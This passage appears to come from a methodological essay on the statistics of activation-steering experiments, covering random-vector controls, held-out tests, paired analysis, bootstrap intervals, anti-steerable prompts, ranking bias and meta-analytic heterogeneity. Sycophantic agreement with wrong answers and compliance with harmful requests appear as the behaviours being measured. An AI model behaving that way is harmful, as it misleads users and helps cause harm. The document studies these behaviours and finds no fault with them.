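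Low agreement between vectors from different extraction methods is less worrying than low agreement between vectors from different subsamples. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared vectors from averaged differences with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosine similarity between paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but nearly all the pairs had similar effects on behavior. Similar effects could also mean that neither vector did much, so each needs a comparison with no steering.

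### Testing a direction on unseen questions

Aamir and Bin Adil propose a stricter test to run before steering. They recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B just before each model responded to a user's objection. They looked for a direction that separates the cases where the model switched to a wrong answer from those where it kept the right one. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen switch lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen non-switch, so 0.5 is chance.

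In a pilot with 52 replies to 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on the data that produced it. With 1,536 numbers per activation and so few replies, almost any division of the data would look separable. When the researchers left out each question in turn and scored it with a direction built from the others, the score dropped to 0.53.

They repeated this with more data and two controls. In one, they shuffled the labels within each question to measure how high meaningless directions score. In the other, they ran the same procedure on a distinction that certainly exists, whether the prompt contains an objection. To count as usable, a direction had to score at least 0.70, a threshold they set in advance, and score higher than the directions from shuffled labels.

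| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Control: objection present or absent | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model's direction passed, so Aamir and Bin Adil did not steer with them. The control shows that the procedure works, but it is a very easy case, so a perfect score on it doesn't show that the test would detect a subtle direction. The two failures are a good reason to distrust a sycophancy vector from a similar setup, but they don't establish that sycophancy in these models is hard to steer. The results may differ in larger models or other parts of the network.

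### Random vectors of equal length

Any large disturbance can change a model's answers, so a steering vector's effect needs to be compared with that of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer. Buchan's random vector produced a gap of only 7.3 points between sycophantic and factual agreement, compared with 74.6 for the real vector.

The results in *Playing Devil's Advocate* are less clear-cut. On Gemma, ten random vectors changed the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by −0.15 on average, and the vector for each critical role, such as the skeptic, was 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that average. On Qwen, the random vectors changed the log-odds by −0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average. Part of the apparent success on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever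 the vector's direction.

The difference in base rates may explain this. Without steering, Qwen chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time and Gemma 59.7%. If a disturbance makes answers more random, it moves the rate on two-option questions toward 50%, and Qwen started much further from 50%. Two models are too few to establish this, but the same effect would distort comparisons between behaviors. Almost any vector would seem to work well for steering a behavior down from 90%, but not from 50%. Each behavior therefore needs its own random vectors, at its own layer and strength.

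Ordinary random vectors may be too weak a comparison, since most hardly affect the answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* also built vectors by mixing real activations at random and keeping only the part that influences the choice of letter. These vectors disturbed the models' answers almost as much overall as the corresponding part of the real vector. But they shifted the probability difference between the intended letters by only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the real one.

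## Estimating uncertainty and variation across prompts

Even a gap that remains after these checks may be due to chance, because each effect comes from a limited number of prompts and replies. Each effect may also be an average over some prompts where steering increased the behavior and others where it reduced it.

### Testing the difference between two effects

In the constructed example, the log odds ratio is −0.85 for sycophantic agreement and −1.24 for harmful compliance. If we treat the steered and unsteered replies as independent samples, the standard error of a log odds ratio (the typical size of its chance error) depends only on the four counts:

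$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1d}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of unsteered replies with and without the behavior, and $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers for steered replies. An estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval.

| | Log odds ratio | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | −0.85 | 0.21 | −1.26 to −0.44 |
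| Harmful compliance | −1.24 | 0.67 | −2.55 to 0.07 |
| Difference (harmful minus sycophantic) | −0.39 | 0.70 | −1.76 to 0.98 |

The effect on sycophantic agreement is statistically significant because its interval excludes zero, while the effect on harmful compliance just misses significance. The estimate for harmful compliance is larger, but it is less precise because it rests on 10 and 3 harmful replies. Concluding that steering works on sycophancy but not on harmful compliance would be the mistake that Gelman and Stern (2006) describe in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. To compare two effects, a researcher has to test the difference between them.

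The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.21^2+0.67^2}=0.70$, and the interval for the difference includes zero, so these data are not enough to tell which behavior shifted more in log-odds. They also don't establish that the effects are equal, because the interval includes a much larger shift in either behavior. The researcher would need about 5,000 prompts per behavior instead of 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.39.

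The same counts do give a ranking in percentage points. Sycophantic agreement fell by 16.5 points more than harmful compliance, with an interval of 6.5 to 26.5. More precise estimates would not resolve this conflict between the scales.

The mistake can also occur with results far from the threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which they would consider strong evidence. The two results are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from identical experiments, the difference between them could easily be due to chance, because it is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

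### Running the same prompts with and without steering

Researchers usually run the same prompts in both conditions, so the samples are not independent. A prompt that elicits sycophancy without steering is more likely than others to elicit it with steering. A paired analysis uses this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two average scores on the same questions:

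$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_0^2+\text{SE}_1^2-2r\,\text{SE}_0\,\text{SE}_1}$$

The correlation $r$ measures how consistently questions that score high in one set also score high in the other. A higher $r$ makes the standard error smaller.

Suppose steering corrected 50 sycophantic replies and spoiled 10 good ones, and corrected 7 harmful replies and spoiled none. The totals are the same as before, but pairing reduces the standard errors of the log odds ratios to about 0.16 and 0.49. The interval for harmful compliance is now −2.20 to −0.28, so that effect has become significant too. The difference between the behaviors is still −0.39, with an interval of −1.40 to 0.62, so we still can't tell which effect is larger. Pairing narrows this interval only by making each effect more precise, because the two behaviors use different prompts, which can't be paired with each other.

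For measures without a simple formula, such as the share of headroom, the researcher can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 sycophancy prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, keeping each prompt's steered and unsteered replies together.
2. Do the same for the harmful requests.
3. Calculate both effects and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

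This interval still leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of examples used to build the vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* rebuilt steering interventions from five random subsets of the training data, with 24 labeled examples per concept. In Gemma-2-2B, the overall score for a method called Spherical Steering improved by 0.001 on average, but the typical standard deviation between subsets was 0.043. All the methods that learned from the subsets varied to some degree, except one based on a sparse autoencoder. A claim about how well a behavior can be steered, rather than about one particular vector, should include this variation, which the researcher can estimate by also resampling the training pairs and rebuilding the vector each time.

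### Several replies to the same prompt

When a model samples its replies at random, part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and part from the luck of each reply. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Sampling more replies per prompt reduces only the second. With $n$ prompts and $K$ replies to each, the variance of an average score is

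$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompts}}+\frac{V_{\text{replies}}}{K}\right)$$

Miller considers a case where the prompts' true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Two replies per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two thirds.

When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually the larger part of the total noise. On a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference was 11 percentage points without pairing or averaging, and 2 to 4 points with both. A steered model and its unsteered version are probably more alike than the models in most of those pairs, so steering experiments may gain even more from pairing and averaging.

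Sampling more replies per prompt is not equivalent to sampling more prompts. Suppose a researcher samples ten replies to each of 200 prompts, and the rate of the behavior is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts. Treating the 2,000 replies as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, but the correct figure is 2.2. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the replies to each prompt before computing the standard error, or by resampling whole prompts with all their replies, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

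The same applies to similar prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. In Miller's data, accounting for this dependence roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. Buchan's sycophancy experiment ran 20 trials on each of only six true statements, so its 120 replies give precise rates for those six facts but much weaker evidence about facts in general.

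Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes replies less random, because this changes the behavior under study and can turn noise within questions into variance between them. When the questions' rates are evenly spread from 0% to 100%, always choosing the most likely option pushes every rate to 0% or 100%, which triples the variance between questions. On two-option questions, researchers can avoid prediction noise entirely by using the answer probabilities or logits instead of sampled answers.

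### When a count is zero

If steering had eliminated harmful compliance in the sample, the log odds ratio would be infinite. Adding 0.5 to each count would change it to −3.10. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* describes this correction as common practice. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.45, which gives an interval of −5.94 to −0.25.

That interval is symmetric, even though zero harmful replies give almost no information about how large the reduction could be and much more about how small. Firth's method, which *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* recommends for its finite estimates, handles this better. It adds a penalty to logistic regression that pulls extreme estimates toward zero. With only two conditions, the estimate is still −3.10, but researchers can calculate the interval from the shape of the penalized likelihood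 instead of from a standard error. The interval then runs from about −8.0 to −1.0.

Zero counts also disrupt the bootstrap. With three harmful replies among 200 prompts, about 5% of resamples contain none of them, so the lower end of a 95% interval for the log odds ratio is infinite. Adding 0.5 to the counts in every resample prevents this but makes the interval depend on the correction.

If the model never complied, either with steering or without it, the data contain no information about the odds ratio. The Cochrane handbook for medical reviews makes the same point about trials without events. The true rate may still be above zero, since a rate of up to about 1.5% is consistent with no compliance in 200 requests. Testing a larger number of harmful requests would help, especially ones that the unsteered model sometimes complies with.

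### Prompts that move the wrong way

Even a precisely estimated average shift can differ from the shift on most prompts. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference in favor of a behavior, and adds 2 in favor of whichever answer is labeled B. The total shift toward the behavior is +3 when B is the answer that shows it and −1 when A is. If each letter shows the behavior on half of the prompts, the average shift is +1, the same as for a vector that adds 1 on every prompt, but half of the prompts are anti-steerable, meaning that the vector shifts them away from the behavior.

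Tan and colleagues identified this problem in 2024 by fitting a separate steerability slope to each prompt in 40 multiple-choice datasets, using two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable, meaning that their slopes were negative. Datasets with low typical slopes often had two clusters of prompts, sometimes one with positive slopes and one with negative slopes.

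Some of the variation across prompts came from the answer format. One corrigibility vector worked better when the answer matching the behavior was B, and one self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes" than "No". These biases remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the A/B and Yes/No answers when they built the vectors. The format explained a large share of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

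If "Yes" is the sycophantic answer on most sycophancy questions but the refusing answer on few refusal questions, sycophancy could look easier to steer than refusal just because of the wording. Reporting the effect separately for each answer letter and word would reveal this.

### What predicts reliable steering

Braun looked in the training activations for the cause of the reversals. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun tested vectors for 36 behaviors on 500 questions each, and counted a prompt as anti-steerable if the logit difference fell when the vector was added once. About a third of all prompts were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

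Two properties of the training data predicted which behaviors would respond reliably to steering. One was directional agreement, the average cosine between each training pair's activation difference and the final vector. The other was how well activations for matching and opposing answers separated along the vector's direction. When the pairs' differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, which makes the final vector shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the final vector for the most steerable behaviors, but more than four times as long for the least steerable.

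Braun then tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples made the pairs agree more in direction, but no version clearly steered better, and steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of prompts. Directional agreement may therefore indicate that a behavior is easy to steer, but increasing it may not make the behavior easier to steer. However, Braun tested every vector on questions in the original format, which may have favored the original training prompts.

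The seven vectors for a behavior tended to succeed or fail together, but their effects on individual prompts agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated. A prompt that reverses under one vector may respond normally to another, so "anti-steerable" describes a prompt only in relation to a particular vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the search for predictors to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the vector divided by the variation among activations of the same kind. It correlated with the steerability slope at r = 0.76. Part of this correlation may arise because a longer vector raises the ratio and usually also the slope. The cosine measure, which does not include length directly, did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 within individual models. Both studies are correlational, so neither shows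 that better separation causes better steering.

### How sampling noise creates apparent reversals

A comparison of sycophancy and refusal should define "anti-steerable" and report the share of anti-steerable prompts beside each average effect. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) calls about a quarter of its prompts anti-steerable because they hardly responded at ordinary strengths, which is different from shifting opposite to the intended direction.

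In free text, chance can greatly inflate the share. The following table gives the expected percentage of prompts on which the behavior appears more often with steering than without, even though steering doesn't increase its true rate on any of them. In the first two cases, every prompt has the rates of the constructed example. In the third, the vector has no effect.

| Replies per prompt in each condition | Sycophancy, 50% to 30% | Harmful compliance, 5% to 1.5% | Useless vector, 50% to 50% |
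|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 6% | 38% |
| 20 | 7% | 11% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 5% | 47% |

With one reply per condition, sycophancy appears to have ten times as many reversals as harmful compliance, but with 20 replies it has fewer. Adding a few replies can raise the share of prompts that show a reversal, because the extra replies break ties between the two conditions. The raw share depends so much on the base rate and the number of replies that researchers can't use it to compare behaviors without accounting for noise.

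One way to do this is to sample a second batch of replies for the prompts that seemed to reverse. If the reversals were only noise, these prompts will respond like the rest. Another is to fit the mixed logistic model described earlier, which separates true variation in the shift from sampling noise. If the true shifts are normally distributed with a mean of −0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 4% of prompts are anti-steerable.

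Logit differences have no sampling noise, so the reversals that Tan and colleagues and Braun measured are real changes in the models' outputs. But a random vector that favored neither direction would also lower the logit difference on about half of the prompts, so a share of reversals near 50% doesn't mean that a steering vector has a strong, opposite effect on those prompts. The natural comparison is the share for random vectors of the same length, and the typical size of the reversals shows whether they matter.

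### Ranking many behaviors

Ranking 50 behaviors by their estimated steering effects will exaggerate the effect on whichever behavior comes first. Suppose steering shifts all 50 by exactly −0.85 in log-odds, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.21. On average, the top-ranked behavior will show a shift of about −1.32 and the bottom-ranked one about −0.38, so the first will appear more than three times as responsive as the last. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that this bias is greatest when many candidates are close together. Rare behaviors have the noisiest estimates, so they are especially likely to end up at the top or bottom.

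Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the problem on language model leaderboards. On a test of 500 programming tasks, the two leading models both scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 percentage points too high. They repeatedly sampled 268 tasks with replacement and ranked all 173 models again. They sampled fewer than 500 tasks because the ordinary bootstrap can fail when candidates are nearly tied. The 80% rank intervals for both leaders ran from first to sixth place, and the data could not separate the 13 models in the top group.

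To apply this procedure to steering, the researcher should resample prompts separately within each behavior, because behaviors don't share prompts the way models on a leaderboard share tasks.

Researchers can also derive rank intervals directly from tests of differences. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that compares each candidate with all the others. If 4 of 50 behaviors respond clearly better than sycophancy and 30 respond clearly worse, sycophancy ranks somewhere between 5th and 20th. The intervals for the differences must be wide enough to cover 49 comparisons at once, or all 1,225 pairs if the researcher makes claims about the whole table.

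As with the choice of steering strength, the simplest safeguard is to pick the top-ranked behavior on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. When Xu and colleagues checked leaderboards this way, the winner's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average, and their correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. Using new prompts removes the exaggeration that comes from selecting the highest score, but the top-ranked behavior may still not be the most steerable.

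Tan and colleagues' ranking of datasets was fairly similar in both models (rank correlation 0.77), so it was probably not mostly noise. But both models answered the same questions, so any luck in the choice of questions would have affected both rankings.

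## Measuring variation across behaviors and models

A ranking of many behaviors doesn't show how much the true effects differ, because sampling error alone would make the estimates vary. Medical researchers face this problem in meta-analysis, which combines results from separate trials. They call variation among the true effects heterogeneity. Their methods also apply to steering if we treat each behavior or model as a trial.

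### The random-effects model

The usual starting point is the random-effects model, in which each behavior has its own true effect:

$$y_i=\theta_i+e_i,\qquad \theta_i\sim N(\mu,\tau^2),\qquad e_i\sim N(0,s_i^2)$$

Here $y_i$ is the estimated effect on behavior $i$, such as a log odds ratio, and $\theta_i$ is the true effect, which we would measure with an unlimited number of prompts. The sampling error $e_i$ has standard error $s_i$. The true effects come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. If $\tau^2$ is zero, steering works equally well on all the behaviors, and any ranking of them is due to sampling error.

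Cochran's Q measures how far the estimates lie from their weighted average $\bar y$, with more weight on the precise ones:

$$Q=\sum_i w_i(y_i-\bar y)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2}$$

With $k$ behaviors and no real differences, Q would be about $k-1$. A common formula, due to DerSimonian and Laird, turns the excess into an estimate of $\tau^2$, and the same excess gives the statistic I²:

$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i-\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i},\qquad I^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}$$

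Both count as zero if the result is negative. I² is the share of variation among the estimates that comes from real differences rather than sampling error.

Suppose a researcher steers a model toward five behaviors and gets log odds ratios of 0.4, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. Each has a standard error of 0.2, roughly what 200 prompts per condition give when the rates are not extreme. The average is 1.3, and the squared deviations from it add up to 2.28. Dividing by the squared standard error, 0.04, gives Q = 57, far above the 4 expected from sampling error alone. The estimates have a variance of 0.57, of which sampling error accounts for 0.04, so $\tau^2$ is 0.53 and I² is 93%.

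The standard deviation $\tau$ is easier to interpret than $\tau^2$ because it has the same unit as the effects. Here $\tau$ is 0.73, so a behavior one standard deviation above the average has about twice the odds ratio of an average behavior.

### Why large prompt sets make I² uninformative

If the researcher uses four times as many prompts and gets the same five estimates, the standard errors fall to 0.1:

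| | Standard error 0.2 | Standard error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 57 | 228 |
| I² | 93% | 98% |
| τ² | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Using more prompts barely changes $\tau^2$, because the behaviors still differ as much in their response to steering. $I^2$ rises because it compares real variation with sampling error, which shrinks as prompts are added. With enough prompts, $I^2$ approaches 100% however small the real differences are.

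This matters most when the differences are trivial. Suppose the true log odds ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, so that about two thirds of the odds ratios lie within roughly 10% of the typical one. I² would be around 20% with 200 prompts per condition and around 80% with 3,200. Under a popular rule of thumb, 25% is low and 75% is high, so the same negligible variation would count as low in the small experiment and high in the large one.

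I² shows how much of the variation among estimates is noise, which is useful to know before ranking them. But researchers should report $\tau$ to describe how much behaviors differ.

### A measure that does not depend on the number of prompts

$\tau$ depends on the effect measure, so researchers can't directly compare a $\tau$ for log odds ratios with one for standardized mean differences. Yang and colleagues, who also worked on converting between those two measures, propose a figure for log odds ratios that avoids both this problem and the dependence on sample size:

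$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\pi^2/3}$$

The constant $\pi^2/3$, about 3.29, is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. Under the threshold model described earlier, it represents how much individual replies vary in the underlying degree of the behavior. The formula therefore compares variation between behaviors with variation between replies, and adding prompts doesn't systematically raise the result. In the example, the result is 0.14 with the larger standard errors and 0.15 with the smaller ones.

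Yang and colleagues tried the measure on their five fluoxetine trials. Converting the differences in symptom scores to log odds ratios raised $\tau^2$ from 0.042 to 0.138, but the new measure was 0.040 on both scales. Using the trials' actual response rates gave 0.026. Consistency across scales would help a steering researcher who has judge grades for some sets of behaviors and rates for others.

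The measure's labels are less helpful. Yang and colleagues call values up to 0.2 "low", using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 for agreement between observers. Under these bands, the five behaviors would show low heterogeneity, although their odds ratios run from 1.5 to 11. From a base rate of 50%, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise the behavior to 60%, and an odds ratio of 11 would raise it to 92%. At the top of the "low" band, $\tau$ is about 0.91, and the largest odds ratios in the middle 95% are 35 times the smallest.

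The label is low only relative to the large variation among replies. Someone choosing which behaviors to steer would learn more by comparing $\tau$ with the average effect or with the smallest difference that would affect the choice.

Five behaviors also give a poor estimate of $\tau^2$. Its standard 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 4.7, which corresponds to 0.05 to 0.59 on the new measure. That range extends from "low" to what Yang and colleagues call "substantial". Quadrupling the number of prompts would hardly narrow the interval, because its width depends mainly on the number of behaviors.

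### Pooling effects with different units

None of these statistics describes the size of the variation if the effects have different units. For example, Pinto compared chat and agent settings in five models. For each model, Pinto subtracted the half-effect dose in chat from the half-effect dose as an agent, then tested whether this shift varied between models. Q was 712.5 on 4 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of models), I² was 99.4%, and $\tau$ was 9.4.

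Gemma alone accounts for 93% of Q. Its doses are on a far larger scale than the other models', so its half-effect dose fell by 886 units, while no other model's moved by much more than 12. The $\tau$ of 9.4 is meaningless here, since a normal distribution with that standard deviation would essentially never produce a shift of −886. $\tau$ is this small because Gemma's shift has a standard error of about 35 units, so it gets almost no weight compared with models whose doses are on smaller scales.

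The evidence that the models differ is more reliable than the estimate of how much they differ. Gemma's shift is about 25 times its standard error, a ratio that would not change with the unit of dose. Without Gemma, Q is still 49.6 on 3 degrees of freedom. I² stays at about 99% when Pinto uses the unitless log ratio of the two doses.

The log ratios range from −1.01 to +0.19 across the six combinations of model and steering direction that passed Pinto's main validity check, so steering in the agent setting takes between 36% and 121% of the chat dose. Their standard deviation is about 0.42, which includes some sampling error. Pinto uses the pooled analysis in raw units only as evidence that the shifts vary, and does not report an average shift from it.

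### Different sizes or opposite signs

I² and $\tau$ also don't depend on the average effect. If all five log odds ratios in the example were 1.3 lower, they would run from −0.9 to 1.1, and steering would have backfired on three of the five behaviors. Q, I², $\tau^2$ and Yang and colleagues' measure would not change. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns of this problem in medicine, where neither I² nor $\tau$ can distinguish between a treatment whose benefit varies from small to large and one that helps in some trials and harms in others.

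*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether signs of a successful run in one software agent configuration mean the same in others. The study covers 64,380 attempts to fix real software issues by 126 configurations, each of which pairs a language model with a framework that supplies its tools and workflow. For each configuration, the researchers calculated how strongly features such as run length were associated with success, then treated the configurations as trials in a meta-analysis. For every feature in the table, 119 configurations had enough successes and failures to include.

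| Feature | Average effect | I² | Lower values go with success | Higher values go with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.320 | 91.4% | 111 configurations | 4 configurations |
| Error rate | 0.006 | 69.4% | 47 configurations | 48 configurations |

The effects are rank correlations between −1 and 1, and the remaining configurations had effects near zero. The number of turns has a more consistent direction of effect than the error rate, even though its higher I² indicates more variation between configurations. Shorter runs are more successful in nearly every configuration, and only the strength of the association varies. The error rate's association with success is positive in about as many configurations as it is negative.

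With about 500 runs per configuration, roughly half of them successful, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05. Combining this with the two I² values gives a rough estimate of $\tau$, about 0.17 for the number of turns and 0.08 for the error rate. The average correlation for turns is almost two standard deviations above zero, so few configurations fall below zero. The average for the error rate is practically zero, so even a small spread puts configurations on both sides of zero.

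Ma and colleagues therefore report the number of positive and negative effects beside I². This count also depends on how precise the estimates are, although they argue that it does not. If the error rate had no relation to success in any configuration, sampling error alone would split the estimates about evenly between positive and negative. The split of 47 to 48 is evidence of opposite effects only because I² shows more variation than chance would produce. Even so, a typical true effect of 0.08 is not much larger than the standard error, so some of the 95 signs are probably wrong. The same caution applies when a steering study counts the behaviors on which a vector backfired.

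Ma and colleagues also asked whether the framework or the language model explained the variation. For the number of turns, framework accounted for 64% of the variance in true effects and model family for 10%. But there were 43 frameworks and only six model families, and a factor with many categories can explain much of the variance by chance. When they shuffled the framework labels, the labels still explained 33% of the variance on average, and more than 45% in 5% of shuffles. The 64% for turns is well above that, but framework did no better than chance for six of the 13 features they tested this way.

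The same check applies to any claim that a behavior's category explains how well it can be steered. With 50 behaviors in five equal categories, random labels would explain about 8% of the variance in the estimated effects, and with 20 categories they would explain about 39%.

### Predicting the effect on another behavior

A prediction interval combines the average effect with the variation around it. It gives a range for the true effect on a new behavior from the same population:

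$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ comes from a t distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom. In the example, the average of 1.3 has a standard error of 0.34, and the multiplier for five behaviors is 3.18. The 95% prediction interval is therefore −1.25 to 3.85, or odds ratios from 0.29 to 47. Steering increased all five behaviors, but the interval is wide enough to include a strong reduction in a sixth.

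The average effect is known more precisely, with a conventional 95% interval of 0.64 to 1.96. That calculation treats $\tau^2$ as known, but Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, caution that this may be inappropriate with few studies. The Hartung–Knapp method, one of the alternatives they examined, gives a wider interval of 0.36 to 2.24, but the average effect is still clearly positive.

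Much of the prediction interval's width comes from having so few behaviors. With 20 behaviors and the same average and $\tau^2$, it would shrink to −0.27 to 2.87. With the original five behaviors and four times as many prompts, it would be −1.31 to 3.91, slightly wider than before. *A 7-Step Guideline for Qualitative Synthesis and Meta-Analysis of Observational Studies* gives three studies as the minimum and warns that the interval can be imprecise when there are few studies. With three behaviors, the multiplier is 12.7, so the interval would usually be too wide to use.

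Researchers also disagree about the multiplier. According to *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, the t distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom has "no convincing theoretical basis", and one widely used program uses the normal distribution by default. Using the normal distribution would reduce the multiplier to 1.96 and narrow the interval in the example to −0.27 to 2.87, the same as for 20 behaviors under the t distribution. A paper should therefore specify which distribution it uses. Both methods also assume that the true effects are normally distributed, as *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out. Five estimates are too few to test this assumption. If steering works well on one group of behaviors and hardly at all on another, a single normal distribution describes neither group.

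Estimating what share of behaviors would respond well or badly can be more useful. If the true effects have a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.73, about 86% of similar behaviors would have a log odds ratio above 0.5, and about 4% would move in the wrong direction. These shares are as uncertain as $\tau$. If $\tau$ were 2.2, the top of its 95% interval, 27% would move in the wrong direction.

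### Does the base rate explain the variation?

If effects vary between behaviors, the next step is to look for a reason, and the base rate is an obvious candidate. Medical researchers have a method for this because treatments often work differently in trials with sicker patients. In Guolo (2021), *Measurement errors in control risk regression*, the basic model is a straight line relating the log-odds in the treated group to the log-odds in the untreated group. For steering, it becomes

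$$\eta_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\xi_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi_i$ is the true unsteered log-odds of behavior $i$, $\eta_i$ the true steered log-odds, and $\varepsilon_i$ the variation that the base rate doesn't explain. A slope of 1 means that steering shifts the log-odds by the same average amount at every base rate. A slope of 0 means that steering brings every behavior to the same average end point, wherever it started. Nguyen and colleagues' two sycophancy results, which started far apart and ended at nearly the same rate, lie on a line with a slope of 0.01.

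Guolo prefers to use the steered log-odds as the outcome, rather than the effect, $\eta_i-\xi_i$, because regressing the effect on the base rate puts the measured base rate on both sides of the regression. If a behavior's base rate is measured too high by chance, its fall under steering also looks larger, so the two appear related even when they aren't.

That change alone does not remove the bias, because errors in the measured base rates also flatten the slope. Suppose steering shifts every behavior by exactly the same amount, so the true slope is 1. The base rates are all fairly close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. Measuring each on 50 prompts adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the errors in the steered and unsteered rates are independent, the expected slope is

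$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.28^2}\approx0.53$$

Measurement error could easily lead a researcher to conclude that steering pulls behaviors toward a common end point. With 200 prompts per behavior, the expected slope would be about 0.82. The problem is much smaller when the base rates differ widely, because the error then accounts for little of their spread. Running the same prompts with and without steering also tends to help, since an unusually provocative set raises both rates.

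In this simple case, researchers can correct the slope by dividing it by the share of the variance in measured base rates that comes from real differences between behaviors. Here the slope and that share are both 0.53, so the corrected slope is 1. When standard errors differ between behaviors or the errors are correlated, researchers need a fuller method. One such method estimates the distribution of the true base rates together with the slope. Another, called SIMEX, adds extra noise to the data in several steps, records how the slope changes, and extrapolates back to no noise. In Guolo's simulations, SIMEX performed satisfactorily in every scenario, and the first method was preferable to a third family of corrections when heterogeneity was large.

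Sharp and Thompson (2000) compared three earlier corrections and found the model behind one of them "seriously flawed". The other two were better than ordinary regression, and one of them can also estimate the level of risk at which a treatment changes from helpful to harmful. In steering, the equivalent is the base rate at which a vector starts to have the opposite of its intended effect.

No correction makes up for a small number of behaviors. *Accounting for Heterogeneity in Relative Treatment Effects for Use in Cost-Effectiveness Models* notes that regressions across trials have little power to detect relationships. They are also open to ecological bias, in which a pattern across groups doesn't hold within them. For example, behaviors with high base rates might steer well because their vectors are better, while a prompt's own base rate makes no difference. Medical researchers often lack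 the patient-level data to check this, but steering researchers have the result for every prompt and can test for the relationship within each behavior.

In that study, adding the baseline risk did not improve the model, possibly because the analysis already used log-odds. A given change in log-odds corresponds to a smaller change in probability near 0% and 100%. The same may happen in steering. If the log odds ratios don't vary with the base rate, the log-odds scale has already accounted for it.

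A researcher with a large set of behaviors could test the base rate alongside other explanations, such as how closely the training pairs agree in direction. Tran and Guolo (2025), in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study-Level Covariates in Meta-Analysis*, extend the corrected regression to include other variables and allow for measurement error in those too.

### Partial pooling

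The random-effects model can also improve the estimate for each behavior. An extreme estimate is more likely than a moderate one to owe something to luck, so it makes sense to pull it toward the average, and to pull harder if it is imprecise. This is partial pooling:

$$\hat\theta_i=\hat\mu+B_i(y_i-\hat\mu),\qquad B_i=\frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2+s_i^2}$$

In the example, $B_i$ is 0.93 for every behavior, so the estimates hardly change. The highest falls from 2.4 to 2.32, and the lowest rises from 0.4 to 0.46. ($B_i$ equals I² here because the standard errors are all the same.)

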